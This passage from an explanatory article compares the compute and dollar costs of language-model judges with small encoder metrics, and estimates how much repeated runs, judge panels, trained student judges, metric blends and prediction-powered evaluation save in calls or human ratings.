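$$\text{operations}\approx 2\times\text{parameters}\times(\text{tokens read}+\text{tokens written})$$

For one answer, this gives:

| Scorer | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations | Operations for written tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 210 million parameters | 500 | 0 | 0.21 trillion | 0 |
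| Judge, 14 billion, one-word verdict | 500 | 1 | 14 trillion | 0.03 trillion |
| Judge, 14 billion, reasoning first | 500 | 1,000 | 42 trillion | 28 trillion |

The judge needs 67 times as many operations as the encoder for a one-word verdict and 200 times as many if it reasons first. The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, which adds only a few per cent at 500 tokens but much more at many thousands.

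Some compute estimates leave out the prompt and count only the tokens a model generates. By that count, the one-word judge would need 0.03 trillion operations, less than the encoder actually uses, and reasoning would multiply the judge's compute by a thousand instead of by three.

### From operations to dollars

Prices for rented graphics processors vary. At round figures of $3 an hour and a sustained 200 trillion operations per second, the encoder would score the million answers in under 18 minutes, for about 90 cents. The 14-billion-parameter judge would take 19 hours and cost $58 for one-word verdicts, or 58 hours and $175 if it reasons first. The encoder can also run on an ordinary computer, where a million answers would take a little over two days at the speed measured for BERT-as-a-Judge.

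The $175 estimate is probably too low. A model processes a whole prompt at once but generates output one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Commercial prices reflect this. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists spring 2026 prices for GPT-5.4 of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and output from the other models it lists also costs five or six times as much as input. If output costs six times as much on the rented processor too, the reasoning judge's bill rises to about $760.

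| Scorer | One-word verdicts | 1,000 tokens written per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, rented processor | $0.90 | – |
| 14-billion-parameter judge, rented processor | $58 | $175–760 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $101 | $1,350 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $380 | $4,875 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $505 | $5,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1,265 | $16,250 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1,515 | $16,500 |

These prices date quickly, and newer models have come out since, but the ratios are probably more stable. Turning on reasoning for a commercial judge multiplies the bill by 11 to 13, about the same as moving from GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4. Reasoning often adds little accuracy when the judge only compares a short answer with a reference, so it's worth testing the judge without it first.

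All of these methods cost much less than human judgement. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 per human judgement and a cent or less per LLM judgement. At $5 each, a million human judgements would cost $5 million. For a test of only 1,000 answers, GPT-5.4 costs $1.27 without reasoning and $16 with it, so using an encoder instead would save little money.

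### A real bill

Pterodactyl, the LLM judge that Garland and Berger entered in the 2026 WMT contest, shows what a full scoring run uses. It read 68.2 million tokens and wrote 10.7 million, using GPT-5.4 without reasoning. At the spring prices, that is

$$68.2\times\$2.50+10.7\times\$15=\$331$$

or the price of 66 human judgements at $5 each. The written tokens were 14% of the total but nearly half the bill, even though the prompt asks only for a score, with no list of errors and no justification.

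The cost is low partly because each call contains up to 20 segments, so the judge reads the instructions once for all of them. If the instructions take 300 tokens and each source text with its translation takes 200, the judge reads 500 tokens per segment in separate calls and 215 in a batch of 20. However, scores within a call may influence each other. All the segments in a batch come from the same translation system, so a judge that grades each text relative to its neighbours would understate the differences between systems.

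Garland and Berger reused the same scores for a separate part of the contest, which was to identify segments free of errors. They applied a cut-off to the scores, which required no further calls.

Running a trained metric the size of COMET-22, with roughly 600 million parameters, on the same number of tokens would cost about 34 cents on the rented processor. That is a thousandth of Pterodactyl's cost, but the $331 difference is small for anyone who runs such a test a few times a year.

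### References, labels and comparisons

Good references can cost far more than the scoring. The finance experts in Krumdick and colleagues' study needed about an hour to write and check each question and its reference. At an assumed $50 an hour, that costs the same as 3,000 verdicts from GPT-5.4 with reasoning. An encoder that needs such a reference therefore costs more than a judge working without one, unless each reference is used to score thousands of answers. However, the judge may be much less accurate on those questions without a reference. References written by a model cost very little, about $40 for the 60,000 that Shi and colleagues used in training, but somebody may still have to check them.

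A developer who can't use an existing encoder has to pay for training labels. If GPT-5.4 provides them, labelling an example costs the same as scoring an answer with it. A new encoder therefore pays for itself only after it has scored about as many answers as its training set had examples, plus a little more to cover the training. Training BERT-as-a-Judge took 20 hours on a graphics processor and cost $60. Labels for 100,000 examples would cost $127 without reasoning and $1,625 with it.

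Pairwise judging becomes expensive as the number of systems grows. Scoring $m$ systems one answer at a time takes $m$ calls per prompt, but comparing every pair in both orders takes $m(m-1)$. For 20 systems and 1,000 prompts, that is 380,000 calls instead of 20,000, and each call has a longer input because it contains two answers. Comparing every system with one fixed baseline, as HREF does, takes about 40,000 calls with both orders, but the systems are then compared with each other only through the baseline.

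### When the judge changes

A metric's weights can stay the same for years, but commercial judges change or disappear. Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024), in *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, warn that providers' internal changes to a model can affect its output, which makes results hard to reproduce. A new model may also need a new prompt. Jawade and Wolfe (2026), in *TQLite*, ran GEMBA-MQM's prompt, designed around GPT-4, on other models. GPT-4 put 89.8% of system pairs in the right order and was 56.7% accurate on single translations, compared with 86.1% and 54.4% for the newer GPT-4o.

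After switching judges, a developer should compare the new one with human ratings again. Collecting 300 ratings at $5 each costs $1,500, which is more than the price of a million one-word verdicts from GPT-5.4. To compare new systems with old ones, the developer also has to rescore the old systems' answers with the new judge. Trained metrics need fresh checks too, but the developer decides when the metric changes.

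The choice of prompt can make a judge less fragile. Garland and Berger knew that the 2026 contest would use a new kind of human rating, so they considered more than each prompt's accuracy on older data. Among prompts that separated good translations from bad about equally well, they preferred one whose results changed little when they moved the cut-off for "error-free".

### Asking the same judge again

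LLM judges give different scores when asked twice, so many users average several runs. Lail and Markham tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and has to give the best one the highest score. GPT-5.4 found the best answer 71.7% of the time with one run and 81.5% of the time with the average of eight. Eight runs cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for reading the prompt once when a user requests several outputs together.

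Much of this gain probably comes from ties, which the test counts as errors. A single run produced ties on 20.4% of questions, and eight runs produced ties on 4.5%. If every tie was between the best answer and one other, giving half credit for ties would raise the two results to 81.9% and 83.8%, shrinking the gain from 10 points to 2. Repeated runs help when one answer must be chosen and the scale is coarse, but they don't make the judge much better at telling good answers from bad.

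Smaller models gained more from repeated runs. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% accuracy at 1.2 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 run. Eight runs of nano reached 71.4%, about the same as one GPT-5.4 run, at 0.4 times the cost. Most of the improvement came from the first three runs. Adding a sentence to the prompt that said what matters for the type of question, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised GPT-5.4's single-run accuracy by 3 points at almost no cost. With that sentence, eight runs of mini matched eight runs of GPT-5.4 without it, at about a quarter of the price.

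Repetition is rarely the best use of money for ranking whole systems. If the budget allows $B$ calls, spread over $n$ prompts, the variance of a system's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{B}$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance between repeated judgements of the same answer. The second term depends only on the number of calls, so using more prompts always helps and repeating never does, as long as more prompts are available. Repetition makes sense when the score of each single answer matters.

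Answers whose scores vary more between runs need more runs. Suppose repeated scores have a variance of 0.1 for one answer and 0.9 for another, and the budget is 100 calls. Splitting the calls equally gives the second answer's average score a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9/50}=0.13$. Giving 10 calls to the first answer and 90 to the second makes both standard errors 0.10. An equal split would need 180 calls to get both that low.

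Saha and colleagues' algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, does this without knowing the variances in advance. It first has the judge score every answer equally often, then sends each further call to the answer with the highest $\bar V_i/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of calls so far and $\bar V_i$ is a cautious, high estimate of the variance. They tested it on 1,000 answers, with two small judges and four qualities, such as helpfulness, and measured the largest error in any answer's average score. For helpfulness with GPT-4.1 nano, the error was 0.27 after 50,000 adaptive calls and 0.29 after 100,000 calls spread evenly.

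Saha and colleagues describe the saving as about half, but this holds for only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, 50,000 adaptive calls gave worse results than 100,000 calls spread evenly, though still better results than 50,000 spread evenly. The method also makes 20,164 calls, about 20 per answer, before it starts to adapt, so it can't help somebody who planned three or eight runs. The "true" score in this test is the judge's own long-run average, which may itself be biased.

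### Calling another judge only when needed

A panel of different judges can cancel some errors that repeated runs of one judge would share, but a panel of three requires three calls per answer. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) reduces the number of calls by using the third judge only when the first two disagree. *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025), a later version of the method, describes it as lightweight voting. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the result is always the same as a full three-judge vote, because a third judge can't overturn two that agree.

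If the third judge is called only when the first two judges disagree, and they disagree on a share $d$ of answers, the average number of calls per answer is $2+d$. If the first two agreed on 80% to 95% of answers, total calls would fall by only 27% to 32% compared with always calling all three. Badshah and Sajjad's first two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, disagreed on up to 20.3% of answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on up to 44.3% of answers to FreshQA, which asks about recent events. At those rates, total calls would fall by 27% and 19%.

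The saving in money is much larger when the third judge is the expensive one. If it costs ten times as much as each of the others and the first two disagree on 20% of answers, the average cost per answer is $1+1+0.2\times10=4$ units, compared with 12 for all three judges and 10 for the expensive judge alone.

Whether the extra call is worth paying for depends on the questions. Badshah and Sajjad gave the judges references and compared their verdicts with those of three people, using macro F1, which averages the F1 for correct and for incorrect answers. On Mistral's answers to HotpotQA, the best single judge scored 0.97 and the vote 0.98. On Mixtral's answers to FreshQA, the best single judge scored 0.78 and the vote 0.94. The second gain is surprisingly large, and it would be unwise to count on one like it elsewhere. Three judges that are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors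 would be right about 84% of the time by majority vote. Judges also share errors, and when the first two make the same mistake, the third isn't called.

Disagreement between two models may be a better sign of error than one model's inconsistency. Lail and Markham ran a small judge eight times and used the spread of its scores to decide when to rely on a larger one. The spread was only weakly related to whether the small judge was wrong. On new examples, mixing the two judges' scores this way reached 80.2%, slightly below the result of running the large judge eight times on every answer.

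### Training a smaller judge

Jawade and Wolfe tried to make translation scoring cheaper by training small judges on the error annotations of large ones. OpenAI's reasoning models marked the errors in translations from public datasets, and another model merged duplicate errors. Jawade and Wolfe kept only the roughly 100,000 translations on which the large judges' scores agreed exactly, and trained Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to reproduce the lists of errors. The table gives accuracy on the WMT 2022 data.

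| Scorer | Uses the reference | System pairs | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | no | 86.5% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained | no | 82.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | no | 78.1% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained | no | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| COMETKiwi | no | 78.8% | 55.3% |
| COMET-22 | yes | 83.9% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI o3, high reasoning effort | no | 92.3% | 56.1% |

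Training helped the 12-billion-parameter judge a good deal, mostly at ranking systems, but didn't help the smaller one. On single translations, even the better judge was slightly behind COMETKiwi and clearly behind COMET-22, which has about a twentieth as many parameters. Ties may again explain much of that gap. Unlike the COMET models, the trained judge also lists errors, so it's a reasonable choice for somebody who needs them. For scores alone, the older metrics are cheaper and about as good.

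Filtering the training examples by how closely the large judges agreed made the student model more accurate. With 20,000 training examples, its accuracy on single translations was 53.5% when the judges agreed exactly on every example, and 51.2% when the training data included examples on which they disagreed widely. A developer therefore has to pay for more labels than the student model will use.

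### Combining metrics and judges

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, save on human labels instead of computing. Their method starts with a description of the task and about 80 human ratings. An LLM writes 17 new judges for the task, mostly prompts for single criteria, and the system adds them to a collection of 48 existing metrics. It selects the 30 that look most relevant from their descriptions and runs them on the rated examples. Then it weights each one by how strongly its scores $X_j$ vary together with the human ratings $y$:

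$$w_j\propto \mathrm{cov}(X_j,y)$$

It keeps the five with the largest weights, refits them, and drops any newly written judge whose weight is negative.

Here are the Kendall correlations with human ratings, using Qwen3-32B for all the judges:

| Task | Best existing metric | One LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Helpfulness of chat replies | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
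| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The blend is clearly better on product descriptions. On chat replies and code suggestions, a single existing metric does almost as well, although some metrics in the collection are large reward models. The travel plan dataset has only 72 examples, and the result there depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini instead of Qwen, the blend's correlation was −0.03 and the single judge's was 0.20.

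Running the blend costs more than running one judge, since up to five scorers have to read every answer, but it doesn't require the thousands of ratings that a reward model usually needs. Ratings beyond about 80 helped little. With fewer than that, Ryan and colleagues recommend using only the newly written judges, because some of the many existing metrics will match such a small set of ratings by chance. They also found that the blend got worse when they built it with one model and ran it with another, so changing the judge model means repeating the whole procedure.

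### What agreement is worth in human labels

Agreement with people also has a price, because a scorer that agrees with them can reduce the number of human ratings a comparison needs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a method called prediction-powered evaluation. People rate two systems' outputs for a small set of $L$ prompts, and the scorer rates both systems on those prompts and on a much larger set of $U$ others. Let $\bar h_L$ be the average difference between the systems in human score, and $\bar m_L$ and $\bar m_U$ the average differences in the scorer's scores on the two sets. The estimate of the true difference is

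$$\hat\delta=\bar h_L+\lambda(\bar m_U-\bar m_L)$$

Suppose people rate system A 4 points higher on the small set. The scorer puts A ahead by 6 points there but by only 5 on the large set, so the small set probably suits A. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate falls to $4+0.5\times(5-6)=3.5$. If the scorer overrates A by the same amount everywhere, that bias cancels because it appears in both $\bar m_U$ and $\bar m_L$.

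With the best choice of $\lambda$, and with $U$ much larger than $L$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)}{L}$$

compared with $\mathrm{Var}(h)/L$ from human ratings alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and machine score differences. The same precision therefore takes a fraction $\rho^2$ fewer human ratings. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them, 0.7 about half, and 0.9 about four fifths. If the large set isn't so large, the reduction in variance shrinks to $\rho^2U/(L+U)$.

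The measured savings are much smaller than in these examples. Gao, Sicilia and Shi computed $\rho^2$ for every pair of translation systems in six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 and averaged the results. The best scorer on each dataset saved between 9% and 19% of the human ratings. The table shows the three datasets that include an LLM judge.

| Scorer | English–Chinese, 2023 | Japanese–English, 2023 | Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 |
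|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 18.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| COMET | 14.9% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| BERTScore | 11.3% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| GEMBA (LLM judge) | 9.0% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| chrF | 3.7% | 4.4% | 7.9% |

COMET saved more human ratings than the judge on all three language pairs, even Japanese–English, where the judge ranked the systems better (soft pairwise accuracy of 0.945, against 0.923 for COMET). The savings depend on how accurately a metric measures differences between individual translations.

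Squaring an ordinary correlation can overstate the saving. On the 2022 Chinese–English data, COMET-22's scores had a correlation of 0.585 with human scores over all translations, which would suggest a saving of 34%, but the actual saving was 9%. As with the pooled scores in Landesberg's study, the ordinary correlation also reflects differences between source texts, which cancel out when two systems translate the same text.

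Suppose a comparison needs human ratings of two systems on 1,000 prompts, at $5 per rating, for a total of $10,000. A saving of 9% to 19% is worth $900 to $1,900, and GEMBA's 6% to 9% is worth $600 to $900. Scoring both systems' answers to those prompts and 10,000 more takes 22,000 scores. These would cost 2 cents with the small encoder and $28 with GPT-5.4's one-word verdicts. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, they would cost $357, a large part of what a judge like GEMBA saves.

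Keeping some human ratings can be better than dropping them altogether, even if the saving is modest. When Gao, Sicilia and Shi used GEMBA's scores alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true human difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with human ratings kept that figure close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone. With very few human ratings, though, the standard test can find differences that don't exist, so the researchers suggest a permutation test instead.

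Newer judges would probably save more, since the best ones in 2026 reached a Pairwise Difference Pearson of 0.74 on single translations. Squaring that figure would again overstate the saving, because it pools all pairs of systems and so includes quality differences between whole systems. COMETKiwi reached 0.60 on the same measure on the 2023 English–Chinese data, which would suggest a saving of 36%, about twice its actual saving.
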